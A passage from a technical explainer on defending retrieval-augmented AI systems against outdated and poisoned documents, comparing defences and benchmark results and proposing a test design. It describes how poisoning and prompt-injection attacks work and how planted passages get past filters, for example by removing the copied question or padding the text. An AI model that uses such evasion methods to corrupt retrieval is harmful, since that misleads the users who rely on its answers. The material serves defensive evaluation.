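Keeping A and B has the lowest penalty of all eight options. With nine passages for Smith and one for Jones, the result is even more lopsided. The software rescales centrality so that the lowest value is 0, so discarding the Jones passage adds no penalty even if it ranks first. RADAR therefore rejects a lone genuine update on a question it has not answered before, as a vote would.

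### Carrying the previous answer forward

When the question comes up again, RADAR adds its previous answer to the graph as another point, the memory node. The cost of discarding this answer is the system's updated belief that it is still right:

belief = (prior × support) / (prior × support + (1 − prior) × (1 − support))

The prior is the average support for the answer among the passages retrieved last time, and "support" is the average among the new passages. Replacing support with contradiction in the same formula gives the penalty for keeping the answer.

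Suppose prior support for "Smith" was 0.8 and new support is 0.2. The updated belief is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 0.5. If prior conflict was 0.1 and new conflict is 0.7, the updated conflict is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. Although most of the new passages contradict "Smith", the loss from discarding that answer is still more than twice the loss from keeping it.

The links to the passages can override this preference. If ten new passages have an average support of 0.2, their links to the old answer add up to 2. When the cut discards the passages that support "Smith", the penalty is 2.21 for keeping the old answer and 0.5 for discarding it, so the cut discards "Smith" too. The memory matters most when few new passages contain anything useful, because the links are then weak.

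The preference also fades quickly, because RADAR recalculates the priors from the latest passages each round. If the system keeps "Smith" this round, the next one starts with priors of 0.2 and 0.7. The same evidence then gives 0.06 for support and 0.84 for conflict, which strongly favours dropping the answer. How long users wait for the correction depends on how often the system repeats the search.

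The formula can't update a prior of exactly 0 or 1. If prior support is 1, belief stays at 1 unless new support is exactly 0, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. A prior conflict of 0 likewise stays at 0 unless every new passage contradicts the answer completely. Priors close to 0 or 1 cause nearly the same problem. With prior support of 0.99 and new support of 0.2, belief is still 0.96. Long-settled facts produce priors like this, since every source agreed on Smith until the day he left. An operator can cap the priors, but even a cap of 0.95 leaves belief at 0.83 in this example.

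Both quantities are averages of agreement scores, which RADAR treats as probabilities. The formula doesn't account for how often a fact changes, so it treats the name of a chief executive and a daily price the same way.

### Results on 500 questions

To test RADAR, Chen and colleagues collected 500 questions, such as "Who is the President of the United States?", and the correct answers for several years. For each question and year they retrieved 50 pages through Google, and a language model wrote a false answer with a document to support it. The questions themselves didn't mention a year. These are the shares of correct answers, with DeepSeek as the answering model:

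| Method | No attack | Poisoned passage ranked 1st | Ranked 25th | Ranked 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 70.8% | 25.7% | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| InstructRAG | 73.4% | 53.5% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| RADAR | 74.0% | 63.6% | 69.4% | 70.4% |

InstructRAG has the model explain which passages are useful before it answers. When the poisoned passage came first, RADAR was about ten points more accurate than the next best defence, ReliabilityRAG. The attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions with RADAR, 27.5% with ReliabilityRAG and 53.2% with plain retrieval.

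In this comparison, every method except RADAR also received all the pages from earlier years, whose old answers could mislead it. A second comparison gave the other methods only their own previous answer, as RADAR has. Without an attack, InstructRAG scored 83.1%, nine points above RADAR. The only attack tested in this second comparison was prompt injection. With the injected passage ranked first, InstructRAG scored 57.4% and RADAR 63.6%. On those figures, InstructRAG gives more correct answers overall unless attackers reach more than about 59% of questions. With the injected passage ranked last, InstructRAG scored 42.2%, and that threshold falls to about 25%. An operator who considers an attacker's answer worse than an ordinary mistake has reason to switch to RADAR at a lower attack rate.

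Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the first round after a true change, which would show whether RADAR recognises the change. The overall score does reward updating, because the correct answer changed in 68.3% of the pairs of consecutive years. But the answers to 22.2% of the questions never changed, and the overall score doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were old answers that RADAR kept too long.

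The memory's own contribution is also unclear. With no attack, RADAR answered 74.0% of the questions correctly with the memory and 54.1% without it. That is a surprisingly large gain from storing an answer that was usually out of date by the next round. The two versions also seem to differ in that the one with memory writes its final answer from the short answers, while the one without it uses the full text of the selected passages.

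The memory was harmful in one published example, a question about the 2016 football world champions. Only one retrieved page was informative, and it ranked second. A poisoned passage in first place outweighed it, and the memory preserved the 2015 answer. The example also casts some doubt on the dataset, because the printed question is about the Men's World Cup, which wasn't held in 2015 or 2016, while the listed answers, Barcelona and Real Madrid, won the Club World Cup.

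### Naming the cause of a conflict

RADAR chooses which answers to keep without determining why they disagree. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model label each conflict as a genuine change, a manipulation or unresolved. A conflict counts as a change only if the text puts the two claims in chronological order and connects them through a specific event, such as a dated revision. A claim looks like manipulation if its supporting passages all give the same account in the same way, or if it contradicts related facts. The conflict stays unresolved unless one of these explanations scores at least 0.75 and leads the next best by 0.25.

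The label determines what the model reads. After a genuine change, the model gets both values, with the old one marked as historical. A suspected manipulation goes into a separate record, and an unresolved conflict stays visible in the prompt.

In this test, Nie and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 2,400 conflicts they had constructed. The system recognised 83.4% of genuine changes and mistook 7.4% of manipulations for changes. When they removed the requirement for a specific event, the system mistook fewer manipulations for changes (4.3%) but also recognised fewer genuine changes (64.8%).

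Against the strongest attack, which used passages written to satisfy the scoring rules, the system misclassified 16.0% of manipulations as genuine changes. At a similar setting, it missed 19.1% of genuine changes and accepted 17.5% of false ones. These two error rates add up to about 37%, compared with 100% for a perfect forgery, so the forgeries in this test still differed from real updates in ways that a model could detect. The main scores exclude cases in which the attacker's passages had replaced every correct one. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that no method limited to the retrieved text can recover the right answer in those cases.

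### Searching for the document that would settle it

If the retrieved passages can't settle a conflict, the system can search again, but repeating the question often brings back more copies of the same claim. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) instead has the model list the competing answers, pick one unresolved fact that would separate them, and search for that fact.

For company X, the system still has to find out whether Smith has left. A company listed in the United States generally has to report a chief executive's departure to the securities regulator within four business days, so the system can search for that filing instead of Jones's name. Copies of the false story are then much less of an obstacle, because if the filing matches the specific query better than each copy does, adding a thousand copies won't push it out of the results.

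Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on 48 invented cases about where an archive stored something. Each case began with a provisional notice and several planted pages that supported the same false answer. In half the cases, one official record gave the true answer. In the other half, the first record only named an archive or a storage rule, and the system had to use that name in a second search. The comparison method used the same language model to write ordinary search queries. Both methods could make two searches and read three results per search.

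| Method | Correct, one record needed | Correct, two records needed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 0 |
| Ordinary queries | 24 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 1 |

In the remaining cases the systems declined to answer. The whole advantage came from cases that needed two records. Socrates-RAG usually put the newly found name into its second query, while the ordinary queries stayed broad and retrieved more planted pages. RobustRAG and TrustRAG, which didn't search again, gave no correct answers because the initial passages didn't contain them.

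The gain is statistically significant but is based on nine cases where the two methods differed. The better method also took about 60% longer, roughly 25 seconds per question instead of 16. In every case, two searches could find a record that settled the question, which won't always be true on the web.

Before giving an answer, both methods had to cite an official record that supported it, or two linked records. The software recognised these records by their text, which a real attacker could imitate, although the planted pages in the test didn't. An operator should therefore confirm the publisher from the system's own source records.

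### How much a second source adds

The value of a second source can be calculated. If chief executives change every five years on average and the system last confirmed Smith three months ago, the chance that he has since been replaced is about 5%. Now a news site names Jones. Suppose the site would report a real change 80% of the time, and would carry a false report 20% of the time if nothing had changed. The probability that Jones has the job is

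(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

The report is four times as likely if the change is real, but real changes are rare enough that it is still probably false. Suppose a second source would report a real change 60% of the time and a false one only 1% of the time. If it also names Jones, the probability becomes

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.01) ≈ 93%

The second source misses more real changes than the first, but its reports are much better evidence because it rarely reports a false change. An operator deciding whether a fact has changed should therefore prefer a cautious source to a fast one.

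If the second source doesn't report the change, the probability that it happened falls from 17% to about 8%, assuming the source has had time to report it. A leadership page that still names Smith is weak evidence against the change an hour after the first story, but stronger evidence a week later.

### Copied reports

The 93% requires that the two sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose the second source sometimes reprints the first one's story without checking it. If c is the chance that it does so, the probability that Jones has the job after both reports is:

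| Chance of copying (c) | Probability that the change is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 17% |

If the second source has a 10% chance of copying the first, its confirmation loses most of its benefit, because it then repeats false stories ten times as often as it would through its own mistakes. Wrongly counting five reprints of the first report as independent evidence would raise the probability from 17% to more than 99%, even though the reprints add no information.

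False updates spread this way even without an attacker. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

Language models don't reliably discount copies of the same source. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an earlier finding that repeating one source word for word sways models as much as real agreement between several sources. For *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), Shao, Rezaei and Kamali ran a test in November 2026 in which they gave models six reports from two sources and told them how the reports were related. Three copies should count as one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of about 2.9. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol closely matched the correct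 weights.

Telling Haiku to count each source only once made it more accurate when the reports were copies, but less accurate when a source's three reports were independent observations, because it discarded real evidence. With independent observations, the instruction also made Opus and Sol less accurate, although they had been almost perfect without it. In an actual search, nobody tells the model which pages are copies. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping records from the same source before the model reads them, but this also requires knowing where the records came from.

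The system can sometimes infer from shared mistakes that one source copied another. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava worked out the probabilities in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). Suppose each source is wrong on 20% of facts, each fact has 100 possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources give the same wrong value for 0.04% of facts, while a copier and its original do so for 16%. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 400. Each shared correct value multiplies them by only 1.2, because accurate sources agree anyway.

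Outdated facts weaken this test. Two independent sites may both name Smith because neither has updated its page. The three researchers' second paper, *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, therefore compares the order and timing of updates. It also estimates how often each source records a change, how often it is wrong and how quickly it updates. An operator could use similar update histories to replace the invented 80% and 20% above with measured rates.

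Researchers tested the method on 12 restaurant websites, which they crawled weekly from January to March 2009. Of the Manhattan restaurants listed, 467 had been removed or marked as closed by at least one site. The researchers phoned all 467 and found that 280 had really closed.

| Rule for deciding that a restaurant had closed | Decisions that were correct | Closures found |
|---|---|---|
| Any site removed it | 60% | 100% |
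| At least two sites removed it | 94% | 34% |
| Weigh each site's record | 83% | 88% |
| Weigh each site's record and discount copies | 86% | 87% |

Requiring two sources, a common rule for avoiding false reports, missed two thirds of the real closures. Weighing each site's record found most of them, with far fewer false alarms than trusting any single site. Discounting copies helped only a little in this test, but it would probably matter more if someone planted the same claim on several sites, which the test did not include.

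The same caution applies to AI agents that check each other's work. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a corpus or search tool may provide much less independent information than three independent agents would.

### Choosing what to answer

A probability doesn't determine the answer until the operator has set the costs. As before, a is the harm from accepting an invented change and m the harm from missing a real one. Let p be the probability that the fact has changed, and w the harm from leaving the question open. The expected harms are:

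- adopting the new answer: (1 − p) × a
- keeping the old answer: p × m
- showing both answers with their dates, or abstaining: w

The system should choose the option with the smallest expected harm. In the table below, w is 0.4 and the two sources have the same error rates as before. The chief executive changes every five years on average and was last confirmed three months ago, so before any report arrives, the chance of a change is about 5%. The price changes monthly and was last confirmed a week ago, which makes the chance about 21%.

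| Question and use | Speed of change | Harm (a, m) | After one report | After independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, in a news digest | Slow | 1, 1 | 17%: keep the old answer | 93%: adopt the new answer |
| Chief executive, for approving a payment | Slow | 20, 1 | 17%: keep the old answer | 93%: show both with dates |
| Price, for a shopper | Fast | 1, 1 | 51%: show both with dates | 98%: adopt the new answer |
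| Price, for an automatic order | Fast | 20, 20 | 51%: abstain | 98%: adopt the new answer |

A single report that a fact has changed is worth showing in an answer about a price but not in one about a chief executive, because prices change more often. For a fact that can't change, the starting probability of a change is near 0%, so even two reports shouldn't alter the answer.

Showing both answers works only if a person will read them. Software that places orders can't use two prices, so it should stop and pass the question to an employee.

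In the payment case, confirmation is not enough to accept the change. A 7% chance of a mistake that does 20 units of harm gives an expected harm of about 1.5, well above the 0.4 from leaving the question open. A third independent source that is ten times as likely to report a real change as a false one would raise the probability that the change is real to 99%. The expected harm of adopting Jones would then fall to about 0.16, and the system could accept the change.

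## Testing for outdated and poisoned documents together

An operator choosing between the old answer and a new one needs to know how often the system accepts genuine updates and how often it accepts false ones. A useful test measures both rates on the same facts.

### Four runs for each changed fact

Suppose Jones really has replaced Smith at company X. The tester makes a copy of the index, so that no false document reaches real users, and asks who runs the company with four different sets of documents:

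| Documents in the index | Best answer | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Old articles that name Smith | Smith, with the date of the evidence, or no answer | Smith, stated as current |
| Old articles and a genuine announcement of Jones | Jones | Smith, or no answer |
| Old articles and a false announcement of Brown | Smith, with the date of the evidence, or no answer | Brown |
| Old articles and both announcements | Jones | Brown |

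The false announcement should match the genuine one in length, style and date, and Brown should be as plausible a successor as Jones. The system then can't tell from the wording which announcement is true and has to use information about the source. The tester should put the genuine announcement on the company's leadership page and the false one somewhere an attacker could write to under the threat model, such as a forum or a supplier's account. If both came from equally trusted sources, no system could reliably tell them apart, and a good score would suggest a mistake in the test.

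The change should also be more recent than the model's training cutoff. The run with only old articles helps to check this. If the model answers "Jones" in that run, it probably learned of the change in training, and the question can't be used to test whether the system accepts new information.

The tester then reports five rates:

- **Adoption of genuine updates:** how often the system answers "Jones" when it has the genuine announcement.
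- **Acceptance of false updates:** how often it answers "Brown" when it has the false one.
- **Use of outdated answers:** how often it presents Smith as the current chief executive.
- **Abstention:** how often it gives no answer, reported separately for each run.
- **Clean accuracy:** how often it is right on ordinary questions, mostly about facts that haven't changed, with no planted documents.

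Three invented systems show why the first two rates belong together:

| System | Adopts genuine updates | Accepts false updates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the newest document | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Checks the publisher | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Ignores updates | 5% | 0% | 5 points |

The test should include both genuine and false updates, because the system that ignores updates would win if all of them were false, and the system that follows the newest document would win if all of them were genuine. The tester should also record whether the retriever returned each announcement, since a better answering model won't help if the retriever never returned the one about Jones.

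### Controls for shortcuts

A system can pass some of these runs by following a crude rule, such as distrusting anything old. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, designed controls that expose such rules. They studied language models that judge whether the documents cited in an answer are still in force. They used 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced.

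For each replaced standard, the judge assessed one answer that wrongly cited the old standard and one that correctly cited the new one. A date control correctly cited the old standard for a date before its replacement existed. A judge that objects to every old document fails this control, as one open model did in a pilot study. A decoy cited an older standard that a newer document had amended but not replaced, so a judge that objects whenever a newer document covers the same subject fails it. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

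Both controls are easy to add for company X. The date control is a question about who ran the company in 2024. The decoy is a recent announcement that doesn't change the answer, such as an extension of Smith's contract. The question used with the decoy is dated before Jones took over.

Shah and colleagues also gave the judges a record of which standards had been replaced, but removed half of the entries. The record then wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The judges had the text of both standards in every case, yet they caught fewer errors with the record than without it:

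| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it brought back false alarms about amended standards. A system that stores valid times faces the same risk, because a blank end date can mean that a fact still holds or that nobody recorded when it stopped being true. The tester should therefore repeat some runs with end dates missing.

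### How many facts to test

If a system rejects all 100 false updates in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research on the harms of medical treatments, gives the rule that after n trials with no failures, where n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials when the true rate is p, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

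p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 100 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 2.95%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 100 trials without a failure is 4.5%.

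Five runs of the same question are not five independent trials, and neither are five questions affected by the same planted document. The limit also applies only to facts like those in the test, but an attacker can look for the questions on which the system is weakest.

### Filters that recognise the test

Copying the user's question into a planted passage helps the passage rank highly, but it also makes the passage easy to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, point out that the released code for PoisonedRAG puts the question at the start of every planted passage. When they deleted the question from the PoisonedRAG researchers' passages and changed nothing else, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions. RAGuard, a filter that measures how predictable a passage's text is and how closely it matches the question, missed 19.1% of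 the passages with the question included and 76.3% without it.

A check for the copied question alone would have beaten RAGuard on the original poisoned passages. It missed none of them and wrongly removed 2.5% of the genuine passages. When the poisoned passages no longer contained the question, the check missed 88% of them.

The table shows how several defences performed on Natural Questions. The last column gives each one's false-positive rate, the share of genuine passages it wrongly removed, averaged over general, medical, financial and legal collections:

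| Defence | Poison missed, question included | Poison missed, question removed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% | 7.0% | 24.4% |
| RAGDefender, which looks for groups of similar passages | 4.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | 3.9% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check | 93.5% | 86.6% | 42.0% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between collections. TrustRAG's clustering removed 1.4% of the genuine medical passages but 66.5% of the financial ones, so an operator has to measure the rate on their own documents. ReliabilityRAG's poor result is less surprising given that its guarantee requires fewer than half of the passages to be poisoned. The attacker planted five passages per question and the filter examined ten candidates, so up to half could be poisoned. Most of these figures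 come from Kumar and Sahaym's own versions of the defences, tested with 40 questions per collection.

They also ran TrustRAG's released code on the five passages that its own retriever returned for each of 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99% of the poisoned passages, but all five passages were poisoned for 86 questions, and it left the model with no passages for 84 questions.

Length can also reveal planted passages. The planted medical passages were much shorter than the genuine ones. When Kumar and Sahaym padded them to a normal length with shuffled words, the miss rate rose from 0% to 82.7% for TrustRAG and from 0% to 98.6% for a filter they had trained themselves.

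Researchers often summarise a filter by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random poisoned passage as more suspicious than a random genuine one. After padding, the trained filter still had a high AUROC of 0.953, but almost all the poisoned passages scored below the threshold for removal. Lowering the threshold until the filter wrongly removed 5% of genuine passages would have cut its miss rate to 32.1%. A deployed filter needs a threshold, so its test should report the miss rate and the false-positive rate at that threshold.

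Published tests often omit false-positive rates or use poisoned passages that are easy to spot. Of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. In at least 8, the poisoned passages contained a copy of the question, and in 5 they had another giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. The tests of ReliabilityRAG and some tests of RADAR used repeated text, so their results may partly reflect how the researchers built the poisoned passages.

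### What a false-positive rate means in a real corpus

A filter that looks accurate in a test can be almost useless when poison is rare. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is poisoned, and a filter detects 95% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, it produces:

| | Passages | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 95 |
| Genuine | 99,900 | 4,995 |
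| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 removed passages (1.9%) are poisoned, so a reviewer would have to read about 54 removed passages to find a poisoned one. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, far below the rates in the previous table, for even half of the removed passages to be poisoned.

Most test sets contain far more poisoned documents. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes runs in which about 15% of samples are labelled as poisoned. At that rate, 77% of what the same filter removed would be poisoned.

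Whether removal is still worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let ρ be the harm from missing a poisoned passage divided by the harm from removing a genuine one. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule under which the system should remove a passage if the probability that it is poisoned is at least

1 / (1 + ρ)

A flagged passage in the example has a 1.9% probability of being poisoned, so removing it makes sense only if missing a poisoned passage does at least 53 times as much harm as removing a good one. Otherwise, the flag should only trigger a further check, such as a search for a second source. The probability can be much higher among the passages retrieved for a single question, because an attacker who targets that question can supply half of them.

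Removing a genuine passage often does no harm, because others repeat the same fact. But if the filter wrongly removes 5% of genuine passages at random, it will remove at least one about 40% of the time when a question has ten. If the removed passage is the only one that names Jones, the answer will be wrong.

Filters may also wrongly remove genuine updates more often than other passages, because genuine updates, like false ones, are recent and contradict older documents. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that they didn't test whether the filters could tell poison from a legitimate correction. A filter's average false-positive rate would then be lower than its rate for genuine updates, so testers should report the rate for genuine updates separately.

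### Errors that a defence introduces

A falling attack success rate doesn't show whether the defence has caused new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared four answers to each question, with and without poisoned passages and, in each case, with and without the defence. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, one planted passage per question and an adapted version of TrustRAG.

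They first scored the answers by string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the text. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 60 questions both with and without the defence, but only because the defence removed the attacker's answer in 20 cases and introduced it in 20 others.

Dahal and Xiong then reviewed all 40 cases by hand. They confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14, the system mentioned the attacker's claim but questioned or rejected it. Under string matching, a careful reply such as "One page names Brown, but the company's site doesn't confirm it" would count as a successful attack. String matching is still common, and *DenialRAG* (2026), an attack study from August, uses it.

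The scoring method can also change which defence looks better. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, string matching counted 46 successful attacks against TrustRAG and 42 against an adapted version of RobustRAG. A language model that judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim counted 7 against TrustRAG and 20 against RobustRAG. By the same measure, telling the answering model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsement from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions and from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA.

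TrustRAG's low rate of endorsement may partly reflect vague answers. On 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, the judge marked the correctness of 147 TrustRAG answers as "uncertain", compared with 80 when no defence was used. The judge was unreliable on correctness, matching the human verdict on only 50 of 98 answers when "uncertain" counted as a disagreement. It was more reliable on endorsement, matching the human verdict in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a clear verdict.

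Automatic scoring can be more dependable when the task is simpler. Ahmed and colleagues had a model decide only whether an answer was current, outdated or unclear, and it matched the final human labels 92.5% of the time. The two people who labelled the answers initially agreed on 76% of them. For the four-run test, people should read at least a sample of the answers, including every answer that a new defence changed.

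Detection can also depend on the number of planted passages. One of Dahal and Xiong's detectors looked for an unusual gap in the retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, it stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks with one planted passage per question, but none of 96 with five. A single planted passage can stand out from the genuine ones, but planted passages may not stand out when they make up most of the results.

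### Questions the model can already answer

Many tests use facts that haven't changed since the model's training. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, took 100 questions about common misconceptions and analysed the ones that each model answered correctly from memory. GPT-4o got 74 right. Adding three passages to the prompt turned some of those correct answers into wrong ones:

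| False passages among the three | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 57% |

In the top row, which serves as a control, three genuine passages alone caused errors in 38% of cases. An automatic search had supplied these passages, and some may have been incomplete or confusing. Without this row, a reader might blame the false passages for all of the 57% error rate.

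A model that ignored every passage would score 0% in each row, the best possible result, but it would miss every change since its training. Tests on Natural Questions have the same weakness. Measuring what a defence loses by favouring the model's memory requires questions about recent changes.

### Errors that build up without an attacker

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested the kinds of decay that affect any neglected corpus. They turned multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, into short reference articles. They then used a language model to damage each article in four ways and at three levels of severity. Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 answers.

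The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity. The "mixed" column shows results when the system could retrieve any version of an article:

| Model | No retrieval | Clean | Wrong fact | Contradiction | Mistyped number | Irrelevant filler | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 75% | 89% | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 52% | 51% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
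| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 100% | 50% | 65% | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83% | 100% | 30% | 42% | 93% | 99% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 99% | 27% | 32% | 89% | 94% | 75% |

The models scored almost the same when the documents were clean, but the best and worst were 48 points apart when the documents contained wrong facts. Knowing more didn't make a model more resistant, since Qwen beat Opus without retrieval but scored far below it when the documents were wrong. Irrelevant filler did little harm, so an operator should prioritize finding articles that are clear, relevant and wrong.

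The mixed corpus contained 12 damaged articles for every clean one, and about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged. Accuracy was still much higher than with wrong facts alone, probably because the models often had some clean evidence. An operator who tested only the mixed corpus would measure 82% accuracy for Qwen and might not notice that its accuracy falls to 30% when every retrieved article is wrong.

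Yang and colleagues intend the wrong facts to represent outdated or badly entered information, but a model invented them, so they were never true. The benchmark therefore measures how much harm a wrong article does, not whether a system can tell when a once-correct article stopped applying. The MMLU questions are also probably in the models' training data.

### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

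The broadest comparison of deliberate attacks is RAG Security Bench, from Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Seven of its 13 attacks try to produce a chosen wrong answer, and the other six try to make the system refuse to answer. These are some of the success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini:

| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
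|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, a version of CorruptRAG | 88% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| Prompt injection | 94% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| Instruction to refuse | 85% | 7% | 8% | 53% | 1% |

The remaining three defences were rewording the question and two filters that look for unusual text or vectors. All three left the success rates in the top three rows nearly unchanged.

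TrustRAG did best by a wide margin, but the comparison may overstate its advantage, because Kumar and Sahaym list this benchmark among those whose planted passages contain the exact question. The bottom row shows why a tester has to report abstention. A defence that withholds answers when attacked may help an attacker who wants to stop the system from answering.

Zhang and colleagues also added more correct passages to the corpus. With the largest addition, PoisonedRAG's success fell from 62% to 3% and CorruptRAG-AK's from 88% to 20%. They recommend this as a simple defence, and it probably works for facts that don't change. But for company X, the extra passages would be old articles about Smith, so the system would also be less likely to accept a genuine report about Jones. The benchmark can't measure this effect because it has no genuine updates.

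### Attackers who know the defence

The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and can try more than once. *ShieldRAG* (2026) gives its simulated attacker the filter's thresholds and allows 0, 1, 5 or 10 rewrites per question, showing it the document's new score after each one. The tester should also state the number of attempts allowed, because if each had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 40% of the time.

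Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own trained filter with up to 500 queries per document, and 97.7% of the poisoned documents got past it, so they don't recommend it as a defence. Mohanty and colleagues report that the first layer of TriShieldRAG failed against the mildest attack of this kind they could construct.

Some published tests of this kind are much less demanding. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which introduced RAGuard, had GPT-4 and human writers reword the poisoned text and found that the filter remained highly effective. Rewording doesn't necessarily remove the copied question, and removing it raised RAGuard's miss rate to 76.3% in a later test. Chen and colleagues tested RADAR with an attack from the ReliabilityRAG study that makes answers ambiguous to avoid an obvious contradiction. It changed the attack success rate by at most three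 points, but it targeted only one part of RADAR.

Because RAGDefender looks for similar passages, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested it against a simulated attacker that made the planted passages less alike. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms, the attack succeeded on 12% of questions.

An attack can fail even without a defence, so it is useful to test attacks on the undefended system first. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports this test for each specially designed attack. One attack couldn't produce any poisoned text for 40 of the 72 test items, and counting those as successes for the defence would have greatly overstated its protection.

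A passage that gets past the filter should count as a successful attack only if it is also retrieved and still contains the false claim. When Kumar and Sahaym disguised both the copied question and the length of the medical passages, their trained filter missed every poisoned passage that the retriever returned. But the retriever returned only 18% of the poisoned passages, so at most 18% could have affected an answer.

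Each time the operator adjusts a filter to stop a new attack, they should repeat all four runs, because the system may now accept fewer falsehoods simply by rejecting more updates, including genuine ones.

### Which benchmarks cover the plan

Existing benchmarks each cover part of this plan:

| Benchmark | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| HoH | Genuine updates alongside outdated passages | False updates |
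| Stale-document benchmark of Ahmed and colleagues | Old evidence, genuine updates, and the same evidence at two dates | False updates |
| Test set of Shah and colleagues | Old and new documents, date controls and decoys | False updates, and answers from a retrieval system |
| RAG Security Bench | False updates, accuracy without an attack, and false-positive rates for filters | Genuine updates |
| RAGStress | Wrong and contradictory documents, and accuracy with clean ones | Dated changes, and genuine updates |
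| RADAR's yearly questions | Real changes, with and without planted falsehoods | A separate rate for adopting genuine updates |
| EvoTrustRAG's conflicts | Error rates for both genuine changes and manipulations | Real changes, since the researchers constructed the conflicts |

Existing tests mainly lack runs that compare a genuine update with a matched false one. A tester could add these by writing a false update for each real change in HoH or the stale-document benchmark. But many of those changes are old enough that current models may have learned them in training.

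The operator's own records are a better source of recent changes. If the system stores the dates when each fact was valid, every fact with a recent end date can become a test question, and the document that replaced it is the genuine update. For example, if Company X cut its refund window from 30 days to 14, a matched false update could give the new window as 21 days. Testing a hundred such changes would take 400 runs, or 600 with the date control and the decoy.

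## Tracing and removing bad documents

A system that passes its tests will still give some wrong answers. Suppose an employee notices on June 8 that company X's assistant is telling customers they have 90 days to return goods, when the real limit is 14. The operator has to find the passages that led to the answer, work out why they are wrong, and remove the claim from everywhere it has spread.

### What the log must contain

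The investigation depends on what the system stored when it gave the answer:

| Stored item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Question and time | Finding other users who asked the same thing |
| Retrieved passages, with versions and ranks | Showing what the model read |
| Passages that a filter removed | Checking whether a defence discarded the true one |
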